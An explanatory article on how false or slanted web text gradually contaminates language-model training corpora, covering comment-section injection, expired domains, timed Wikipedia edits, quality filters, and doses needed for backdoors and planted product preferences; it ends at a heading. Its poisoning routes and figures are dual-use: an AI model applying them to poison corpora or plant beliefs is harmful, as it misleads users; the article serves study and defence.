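# Gradual contamination of AI training data and its effect on the quality of information

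## What gradual contamination is, and why no single event marks it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a huge collection of text that comes mostly from public web pages. Some of those pages are false, some are slanted, and some exist only to influence readers. Training-data contamination means false, slanted or manipulated text in the data a model learns from, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Contamination is gradual when it builds up in small amounts and makes wrong or one-sided answers slightly more common, without a breakdown that a user or the developer would notice.

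### From web page to answer

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, discloses its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the institute built its models. The team started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has been filling that archive for about 18 years. The team took 104 instalments, ending in December 2024, and extracted the text from the page code. It then filtered the documents by length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language, which cut their number from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page on its similarity to a set of good examples, and the best-scoring pages could be included in the corpus up to seven times. None of these steps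 checks a page's claims against the facts, so a fluent false page can do as well as a true one.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The Olmo models were pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1 percent of them from web pages. Each step of training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This adjustment works the same way whether a sentence is true or false. The team then added a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens, more than half of them synthetic, which mostly means text that other models wrote or rewrote. Next, instruction tuning trains the model on example requests and responses so that it behaves as an assistant, and the developer then releases it. Developers can also give a finished model continual pretraining, which is more training of the same kind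 as the first stage, on newer or more specialised text. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system looks up web pages or documents when a question comes in and gives them to the model along with the question.

False text can enter at nearly all of these points. A page's owner can write it, or a stranger can. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections, where a program can post one claim on many sites without their owners' involvement. Synthetic text can carry the mistakes of the model that wrote it. Instruction examples can be false too, though outsiders have less access to them. Retrieval differs from the rest because a false page reaches the answer without any training.

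### Leaked tests, live look-ups and hallucinations

Machine-learning researchers also use "contamination" to mean the leaking of test questions into training data. A model that has already seen a benchmark, a standard set of such questions, scores better on it than it should, so Ettinger and colleagues built a tool to remove benchmark material from their data. Leakage distorts the measurement of a model, but the leaked text is usually correct and need not make the answers users get any worse.

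People often confuse contamination with retrieval, as they did with a hoax in early 2026. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, citing a championship that did not exist. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, presented the story as proof that anyone with a website can poison training data. The timing makes it very unlikely that the claim spread that way. The model described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) had a fairly fresh corpus, yet its Common Crawl pages ended in October 2025, about six months before the report appeared in April 2026. For Olmo 3 the lag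 was nearly a year. A claim that surfaces overnight has almost certainly come through search. Germain also edited the page to say that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously, which fits a live look-up rather than weights that training had fixed months before.

After the owner deletes a false page, retrieval soon stops finding it, but a model trained on the page keeps what it learned. The same page can affect a model's answers both ways, first through search and then, after a crawl, through training. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, medical tools that look things up often face a more pressing risk from hostile instructions hidden in the retrieved documents than from poisoned training data.

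Ordinary hallucination is harder to separate from gradual contamination. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model produces without a false source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to such errors even when the corpus contains none. The simplest case is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday. A model that has seen someone's birthday only once has little basis for preferring the right date to the 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that instruction tuning and later training do not fix this, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. The proof assumes clean data, and they expect the errors and half-truths in real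 corpora to raise the rate further.

So contamination adds to an error rate that was never zero, and a single wrong answer seldom shows what caused it. Asking the same question several times can give a hint, though an unreliable one, as the capital-city experiment below shows. A model that has absorbed a particular falsehood should tend to repeat it, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Kalai's birthday.

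The dependable method is to compare the model with a matched control, a second model trained identically except that true or neutral statements replace the false ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, gave one copy of a model sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and another copy the same sentences with the correct city. They compared the two using direct probes, which ask about the altered fact itself, and a guessing game that depended on the fact indirectly. Outsiders cannot build a matched control for a commercial model whose corpus is secret, but they can run a memorisation test, which gives the model the start of a distinctive passage and checks whether it reproduces the rest. If it does, that is a sign that the passage was in its training data.

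### What sets the effect off, and who is behind it

Much of the research on harmful training data concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a harmless example. The models' developers inserted three Latin words into 25,600 English passages and continued each passage in French, so that the same words would later make the model switch language. A good backdoor doesn't affect the model's other behaviour, so users who never type the trigger don't encounter it.

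Triggerless contamination changes a model's answers to ordinary prompts, so it reaches everyone who asks about the affected subject. It is also much harder to notice than triggered contamination, because a mild preference for one aircraft maker over another does not look like a malfunction the way a sudden switch into French does. Gradual loss of quality mainly involves triggerless contamination.

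Contamination is called data poisoning when someone introduces it deliberately to change how a model behaves. Graf and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a future model to pass their claims on to its users from those who want to damage the model itself. A related term, LLM grooming, refers to publishing large amounts of text in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it.

Much false text has no such purpose. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom they had charged with deliberately lighting fires. The people who shared these posts in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released, were addressing other people. Tian and Rizoiu later used the posts as training data to see what a model picks up from them.

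State-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects, can fall between these cases. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports finding it in open training corpora. A government that floods its own newspapers and apps with one message may be trying to influence only its citizens. Brandon Stewart, a co-author, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that such efforts influence models "sometimes unintentionally", and the team calls the effect institutional influence. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the researchers suspect the effect is a by-product of training rather than a direct attempt at manipulation, though they fear that states may now see the opportunity. Hendrix also quotes an analyst at the monitoring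 company NewsGuard on foreign propaganda outlets that do target models, which would count as data poisoning. Intention matters a good deal for blame and for the law, but it doesn't change how training on the text affects a model.

### Three ways to state a dose

The dose is how much contaminated text a model trains on. Researchers give it as a number of documents, a share of all tokens, or a share of the statements about one fact, so figures for the same text can look very different. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports an experiment at New York University in which medical misinformation made up 0.001 percent of the training data. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that share is 1 million tokens, or about 2,000 articles of 500 tokens each, which one determined person with a text generator could produce.

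The number of articles that make up a given percentage depends on the size of the corpus. In the Olmo 3 mix, 0.001 percent would be 59.3 million tokens, or nearly 119,000 such articles, while the original 2,000 articles would make up only about 0.000017 percent. For an attacker who has to write and place the text, it matters a great deal whether the effect on a model depends on the share of the corpus or the number of documents. For backdoors, there is evidence that it depends on the number. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough regardless of the size of the corpus.

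The third measure depends on what else the corpus contains. If all 2,000 articles make the same false claim about a rare drug, and the corpus has only 500 accurate articles on it, four in five articles on that drug are false. If the 2,000 were instead about a common vaccine with 2 million accurate articles, the false share would be 0.1 percent. A tiny share of all tokens can therefore make up most of the training data on a narrow subject. Waight and colleagues found similar unevenness in one open corpus. They matched 1.64 percent of its Chinese-language documents to state-coordinated media, but the rate was as high as 24 percent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions.

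### Why there may be no incident

In November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites. Tian and Rizoiu classify this as a problem with how sources were selected when a question was asked. Investigators had an offensive answer, the web page behind it, and a company that could change which pages its product used. They rarely have as much to work with when the contamination is in training data.

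One reason no single event marks gradual contamination is that the errors are thinly spread. Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers in every 1,000 on some medical subject, and contamination raises that to 60. Ten more people in every thousand get bad information, but nobody can tell which ten, because the other 50 wrong answers look the same. Some of the additional errors may not even repeat the planted falsehood. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, a fixed rule used the model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. Training the model on false text made the rule pick the planted city more often, but it also increased picks of cities that no training text had proposed, since a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. Anyone reviewing those mistakes one by one would attribute them to ordinary unreliability. Routine testing may not detect the contamination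 either. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that in the New York University experiment, harmful completions rose by 4.8 percent while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

A false page may also be a year old before a model trained on it reaches the public, and some sources are older. The copy of Wikipedia in the Olmo 3 corpus dates from March 2023, so an error that volunteers corrected the following month would still be in the training data of a model released in late 2025. By the time someone acts on a bad answer, the page that caused it may have changed or disappeared.

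A model's weights do not change between releases, so each change happens in one step, on a specific date. But a new release alters thousands of behaviours at once, most of them for the better, and a small shift on one subject does not stand out. False text builds up gradually in the corpora behind successive models, and bad answers build up gradually among the people who use them.

Incident records often miss harm of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a series of filters that a harm must pass to enter a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognise it as a failure of AI. A record must exist, survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. A slightly worse answer about a drug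 is likely to fail the first or second filter, and Mengesha and colleagues place slow, subtle and diffuse harms among those least likely to get through. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes the same weakness in its own data, since slow-accumulating harms "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". A lack of recorded incidents is therefore only weak evidence that no harm is occurring, though it is not evidence of harm either.

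Researchers can still measure the effect on a population, but the result can depend on which population they choose. It may be all the users of a model, or only those who share a language or ask about one topic. An average over everyone can hide a large change in a small group. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, a difference that an English-only test would miss. Graf and colleagues add that languages with little text online may be the easiest to saturate, because a given number of false pages makes up a larger share of what a crawler can find in those languages.

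## How contaminated text gets from a web page into a training corpus

False text on a web page can affect a model's training only if a crawler saves the page, the extraction software keeps the passage, and the filters accept the document. Most pages fail at one of these steps. Until a few years ago, researchers studying data poisoning largely ignored these steps. They assumed that an attacker could place text in a corpus and studied its effect on the model.

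### Expired domains and timed edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get material into a real dataset. One weakness they found was in collections of captioned images, whose publishers often release only a list of web addresses with captions and leave each user to download the pictures. If nobody renews a domain name on the list, whoever buys it next controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images. They bought a few lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched for signs that someone had already done this and found nothing malicious.

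Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is still there when the copying software reaches an article stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit history to estimate that well-timed edits could have ended up in 6.5 percent of English articles. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2 percent, and the highest figure was 25.3 percent. They made no edits themselves, and they expected blocks and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attempt below these numbers.

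Dataset maintainers have only partly adopted the remedies. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, six of the image datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that no longer match if anyone alters it. Three datasets that appeared after the paper first came out had none. Strict checking also discards a great deal of harmless material, because resizing a picture is enough to break the match. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

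Carlini and colleagues suggested holding back each copy of Wikipedia for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that extending the window for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 percent. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency, other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, still treats timed edits to Wikipedia as a viable threat.

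Neither route reaches most of a text corpus. Common Crawl stores a copy of each page when it visits, so its users do not download the page again from a domain that may have changed hands. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Nearly all the rest comes from ordinary websites.

### From the comment box to the corpus

Graf and colleagues looked for a route through those ordinary sites and settled on public comments. They write the chance that planted text reaches the corpus as a product:

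P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The added text is captured if it appears in the plain text that software extracts from the saved page. The last term is the chance that a document containing captured text passes the filters.

To put numbers on these terms, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 instalment of Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4 percent of them. In saved copies of such pages they replaced the real comments with planted ones, which averaged about 38 words, and ran the copies through the tools used for Dolma 3. The text extractor, which strips out menus and other page furniture, kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the documents that remained, 5.5 percent passed the filters. Multiplying 0.034 by 0.719 by 0.055 gives 0.0013, or about 0.13 percent of crawled pages. (The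 paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.) For 100,000 crawled pages, the losses run like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 704 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

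The filters remove most of the pages, but they assess each document as a whole rather than detecting planted text, and a comment is a small part of the document. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2 percent, which Graf and colleagues do not regard as significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. A sincere but mistaken comment therefore has about the same chance of reaching the corpus as one planted by a campaign. The rules and the language filter together kept about 12 percent of pages with comments, not much less than the 15 percent of the whole crawl that Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3.

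The 0.13 percent figure is the share of crawled pages that would carry planted text into the corpus if someone posted on every page with a comment system. Nobody has found contamination on that scale. Graf and colleagues point out that the figure is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 percent, but Wikipedia's is a share of the finished corpus. Most crawled pages never get that far, so the surviving comment pages would make up more than 0.13 percent of it. But a Wikipedia article is entirely Wikipedia text, while an affected page contains only about 38 planted words, so the comments' share would be far smaller if counted in tokens.

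The first factor may also be too high. Graf and colleagues counted every page with a comment system as injectable, but only 84,429 of the 372,883 such pages in their breakdown, or 23 percent, accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03 percent, though the true figure could be higher because people can open accounts. Moderators and spam filters would delete some comments on both kinds of site, but the simulation doesn't account for this because it put the planted text where comments had already been accepted. Graf and colleagues did not post on real websites, to avoid harming them.

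Deduplication may also matter more than their test suggests. It made no difference to survival in their sample, which came from a single instalment, but it removed three quarters of the remaining documents in the full Olmo 3 pipeline, which combined many instalments.

These findings all come from one open pipeline. According to *FLUX* (2026), the pipelines that developers run on Common Crawl use different filters but share largely the same core design, so the stages probably apply more widely than the exact percentages. Commercial laboratories may also crawl the web themselves and handle comments differently. Still, an attack could be feasible even at the lower estimate. Graf and colleagues calculate that getting 250 documents into a corpus, enough for a backdoor in one experiment, would take attempts on 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider achievable with automated posting.

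### Adverts and rewritten pages

Advertising slots also let strangers add text to other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million slots on 330,567 saved pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, whereas an advertising network fills the slot later, when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, so the saved copy usually holds an empty placeholder.

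Some crawlers run the scripts, so the team also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. About three quarters of the slots then held adverts inside separate frames, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's text. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but it was all Google's suggested links and stray computer code, with nothing from advertisers. The team did not analyse sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page like any other text, so the finding does not extend to them.

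Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poisoned text but often leaves others. Graf and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned documents in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 percent of documents, and word-for-word repetitions of a question in 1.0 percent. When the planted text was a trigger followed by a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7 percent of documents and the substance of the answer in 70 percent. Plain claims that one company or product was better than its rival survived in 65.3 percent.

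Rewriting offers real protection against backdoors that depend on odd strings, but much less against triggerless contamination, because the rewriting model treats a fluent false sentence as content to preserve. The test covered one model and one instruction, and the result might differ if the instruction also told the model to drop doubtful claims.

### Why quality filters pass false statements

Most quality filters, including the one used for Olmo 3, score a page by how closely it resembles documents the developers consider good, not by its accuracy. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of these documents from a large set of ordinary ones, then keep the pages that score highest.

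What the classifier learns depends on the two sets of examples. For DCLM, a widely used open corpus, the good examples came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by models. The bad examples were ordinary web text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that this "low-quality" set contains a substantial amount of well-formed text. Nobody labelled either set for truth, so the classifier can learn differences in wording, format and subject, but it has no examples to teach it to tell a correct date from a wrong one.

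Other developers ask a large model to grade a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to predict the grades. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reproduces in full the grading instructions for FineWeb-Edu, one of the best-known filters of this type. Under these instructions, a page earns points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and suitability for teaching, but not for accuracy.

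Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz then tested how much style alone affects a page's score. They used a model to rewrite 100,000 web pages as Wikipedia-style text, instructing it to keep every fact and add none, and scored both versions with three classifiers. Average scores rose on all three, and between 5 and 7 percent of pages crossed the usual threshold of 3 out of 5 only after the rewrite. The score for a customer's account of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it rose from 0.52 to 2.76. The model will have made some mistakes in rewriting, so the percentages are approximate, but average scores rose in all 26 subject areas when they tested the FineWeb-Edu filter by topic.

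In experiments by Graf and colleagues, a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed through the whole pipeline on a page about education and jobs. The page's quality score was nearly 300 times the cut-off for that topic. The score applies to the whole page, so an absurd comment can get through if the article around it is respectable.

Some developers ask for accuracy. *Gaperon* describes a classifier trained on grades from a model that was prompted to consider accuracy, clarity, grammar and depth. This is better than nothing, but a model that grades a page without looking anything up can only compare it with what it learned in training. It may well catch the claim about gravity, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong dose for a rare drug, and the small classifier trained on its grades is less likely still.

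### Which sites let crawlers in

Filters can select only from the pages that crawlers collect, and those pages have changed a good deal since 2023. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell named crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, though earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally obey. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from the news-rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. The share of reputable sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent.

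In May 2025, 48 percent of reputable sites and 3 percent of misinformation sites disallowed Common Crawl's own crawler in their robots.txt files. If the crawler obeyed all of these bans, the sites in the sample that remained open to it would go from about five reputable ones for each misinformation site to fewer than three. This ratio says little about how much text each site holds, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training corpus. Some sites also refuse crawlers without saying so in robots.txt. When the team sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused them. Still, the trend in the published rules is towards careful news organisations being harder to collect than careless ones, even when nobody plants false text.

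### Defences and what they miss

The simplest defence is to leave out whole sources. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of a model for 34 European languages. As Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues explain in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the team first excluded banned web domains, including those that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. They then used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they shared, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

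A domain list misses any article republished at an address that is not on it, which may partly explain what the team saw. Deleting topics avoids this problem, but it removes accurate reporting and honest history along with the propaganda, and leaves the model with little Russian text on the subjects where a slanted source can do most harm. Less text then remains to contradict any propaganda that ends up in another group. The team deleted topics only from the Russian text, so it would need another way to catch the same claims in other languages.

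Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software should separate visitors' comments from the article, then either drop them or filter them on their own. This looks practical, because WordPress, a common publishing system, runs 85 percent of the comment pages they found, and its pages have a fairly regular structure. But dropping all comments would lose corrections and useful discussion, and it would do nothing about a false article that the site's owner wrote. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to any page that accepts comments without an account, which would penalise many honest sites.

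They also propose comparing successive crawls of the same page and flagging pages where new comments have appeared. But web pages change all the time for good reasons. Carlini and colleagues had already observed that there is no realistic limit on how much a page may change between visits, so the size of a change reveals little about whether to trust it. The comparison would also miss a page that was false when first crawled and has not changed since.

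File hashes have the same limitation. They can show that a document matches an earlier recorded version, which is useful if someone checked that version. Nobody checks the billions of pages in Common Crawl, so there is no trusted original to compare with. The NSA guidance acknowledges this. It also recommends keeping provenance records in a signed, tamper-evident log of where each document came from and every change made to it. After someone discovers a problem, the log could help a developer find the source and remove it from the next corpus. But it cannot show that a document is true, and developers have no reason to consult it while contamination builds up unnoticed.

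For crawled data the agencies fall back on consensus, which means trusting an item only if it appears on many sites. This hinders someone who controls a handful of pages, but it is a poor defence against a government that places the same story in hundreds of outlets, or a rumour that thousands of people repeat in good faith. It would also discard facts that appear on only one page. The agencies advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust, but a developer who followed that advice would have to give up most of a typical pretraining corpus. The agencies call filtering false and malicious text from such corpora "a best-effort endeavor".

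Their guidance has another weakness against gradual contamination. It tells operators of AI systems that a sudden, dramatic change in inputs or performance probably means an attack, while a slow one is more likely to be data drift, in which the world moves away from the data a model learned from. This is sensible advice for detecting sudden attacks, but false text that accumulates over several years of crawls would look like drift. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer data, which may contain more of the same text.

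## How much contaminated text it takes to change a model's answers

A false page that gets past the filters is one document among billions and will rarely change a model's answers on its own. Several teams have trained models on planted text to find out how much it takes, and their results seem to disagree. One team created a backdoor with 250 documents. Another increased harmful medical output with about 2,000 articles, and a third planted 100 million tokens to shift a set of preferences. Much of the disagreement comes from what they planted and how they reported the amount.

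### 250 documents and a backdoor

The lowest figure comes from an October 2025 experiment. Researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents created a backdoor at every model size, however much clean data surrounded them, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues note in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). If each planted document was 1,000 tokens long, the 250 documents would make up about 0.004 percent of the smallest corpus and 0.0001 percent of the largest.

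A larger corpus therefore gave no extra protection. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples 100-fold made little difference.

The planted backdoor was very simple and largely harmless, making the model produce nonsense when the trigger appeared. The researchers did not try to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, or test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a commercial assistant. They also left open whether planting more complicated behaviours takes more documents.

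Graf and colleagues correctly treated 250 documents as a threshold for backdoors, and the figure doesn't necessarily apply to other kinds of contamination. In their training runs, the comments promoted one brand over another without any trigger, and shifting the model's preference took far more text.

*Homeopathic Learning* and the 250-document experiment both concern triggers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports how belief in false facts changes with the number of documents that assert them. It describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on texts that asserted 40 false facts. The belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Most of the increase came within the first 100 documents, and the rate stayed below a third even with twice as many documents as it takes to create a backdoor. Fine-tuning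 concentrates the false text, whereas pretraining scatters it among billions of other documents, so these numbers can't be assumed to apply to a web corpus.

### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false statements that needed no trigger to take effect. Their New York University experiment is the source of the widely quoted figure of 0.001 percent. They simulated an attack on The Pile, an open corpus that combines medical papers with web pages and many other kinds of text. They bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and had it write articles that resembled medical research but contradicted accepted practice.

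The false articles covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In a supplement, Alber and colleagues report training six poisoned models and a clean one, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the poisoned models' training text. Even 0.5 percent is 157 million tokens, far more than most outsiders could place.

The well-known 4.8 percent rise in harmful output came from a much smaller dose, 1 million tokens of vaccine misinformation according to Futurism. The team gave models the beginning of a sentence about a vaccine's risks or side effects, let them continue it, and reviewed the passages for harm. A model that had produced harmful text 20 times in 100 would now do so about 21 times if the 4.8 percent is a relative increase, or about 25 times if it means percentage points.

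Generating 50,000 poisoned articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost the team less than $100. At that rate, 2,000 articles would cost about $4, though an attacker would still have to get them onto pages that crawlers visit and filters accept.

The corrupted models matched the clean ones on standard tests that included questions from American medical licensing exams and Indian medical entrance exams, as well as questions about research abstracts. One reason may be that few of the questions concern any one vaccine, since the English test set of MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, has 1,273 questions spread across medicine. Models this small also tend to score not far above guessing on such exams, so their scores have little room to fall. These benchmarks missed the damage, and the equal scores do not show that it was confined to the subjects under attack.

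The team scored continuations of a phrase, which resemble a freshly pretrained model's output more than a chatbot's answer to a patient. The test did not measure how much of the effect would survive instruction tuning.

### Planted preferences, before and after instruction tuning

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had already followed contamination through that later training. The team pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were planted. They then applied instruction tuning and preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of response people favour. Until then, researchers had mostly approximated pretraining poisoning by fine-tuning existing models.

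Three of their four attacks used triggers. One made the model produce gibberish and another made it repeat its private instructions, and both effects survived the later training. The third trigger was meant to switch off safety training but did not reliably do so. For the fourth attack, which used no trigger, the team chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. They wrote conversations in which the assistant always preferred the chosen product or gave the wrong fact, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They then tested which of two opposite answers a model rated as more probable on questions that were not in its training data. After all the training, the poisoned models still tended to favour the planted answers.

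Zhang and colleagues also report a 0.001 percent figure, but only for the gibberish backdoor. They tested doses below 0.1 percent on that attack alone, not on planted preferences or facts, because it was their most potent attack and each pretraining run was expensive.

Their 0.1 percent is also closer to the medical result than it looks. It amounts to 100 million tokens, which covered 100 separate claims. If the claims shared the tokens equally, each had about 1 million, or 0.001 percent of the corpus. That is close to the amount of vaccine misinformation in the experiment by Alber and colleagues, although vaccines are a broader subject than a comparison between two printers.

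Graf and colleagues later tested triggerless preferences at lower doses. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They added short exchanges to this text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of names, they wrote 60 examples, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. Each test compared two completions that differed only in which name they favoured, and the team recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability.

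When contaminated text made up 0.001 percent of training tokens, the smallest model preferred the planted name 3.0 percentage points more often than its clean version did. The largest model's preference rose by 11.2 points, from 52.5 to 63.7 percent of tests. At 0.1 percent, the increase was between 18.6 and 20.7 points at every model size, which suggests a limit to how far this kind of text can shift a model's preference.

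Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At 0.001 percent contamination, the effect in the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. There were only 60 held-out comparisons across the three pairs of names, so 2.3 points is between one and two comparisons, and chance could explain a good part of it.

The format of the planted text also affected how much of the shift remained after tuning. At 0.1 percent, all three formats shifted the largest pretrained model by 18 or 19 points. After tuning, a shift of more than 2 points remained for text laid out as a conversation or labelled as a question and answer, but none remained for text with no labels. Unlabelled text is the most like ordinary comments and the hardest to filter out. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their planted text as chats, so the preferences they found may have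 persisted partly because the chats resembled the later training.

### Count or proportion

The larger models in Graf and colleagues' runs appear more susceptible to a given dose in large part because the dose is measured as a percentage of the training data. The team trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a bigger model also had a bigger corpus. At 0.001 percent, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 26,000 planted tokens and the 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 520,000. The comparison changes when runs with similar numbers of planted tokens are paired. The token counts below are calculated from the model sizes.

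| Parameters | Planted tokens | Share of corpus | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 150 million | 600,000 | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 2.8 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |

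Before tuning, 260,000 planted tokens in the smallest corpus had about the same effect as 284,000 in a corpus 11 times as large. The match is poorer in the middle pair, but the number of tokens still predicts the shift much better than the percentage does. This extends the finding about backdoors, at least roughly, to contamination without a trigger. The evidence is weaker, though, because the larger corpora were used to train larger models, which may learn more from each example. That could hide a loss of effect from dilution. Separating the effects of model size and corpus size would require training models of one size on corpora of different sizes.

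The amounts are also well above 250 documents. An exchange of about 38 words is roughly 50 tokens, so 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 planted comments. With only 40 distinct texts, each would have appeared about 260 times. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, about 4 percent of planted comments survived both text extraction and filtering, so an attacker would have to post roughly 250,000 comments to get 10,000 into a corpus.

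### Why a false claim needs more text than a trigger

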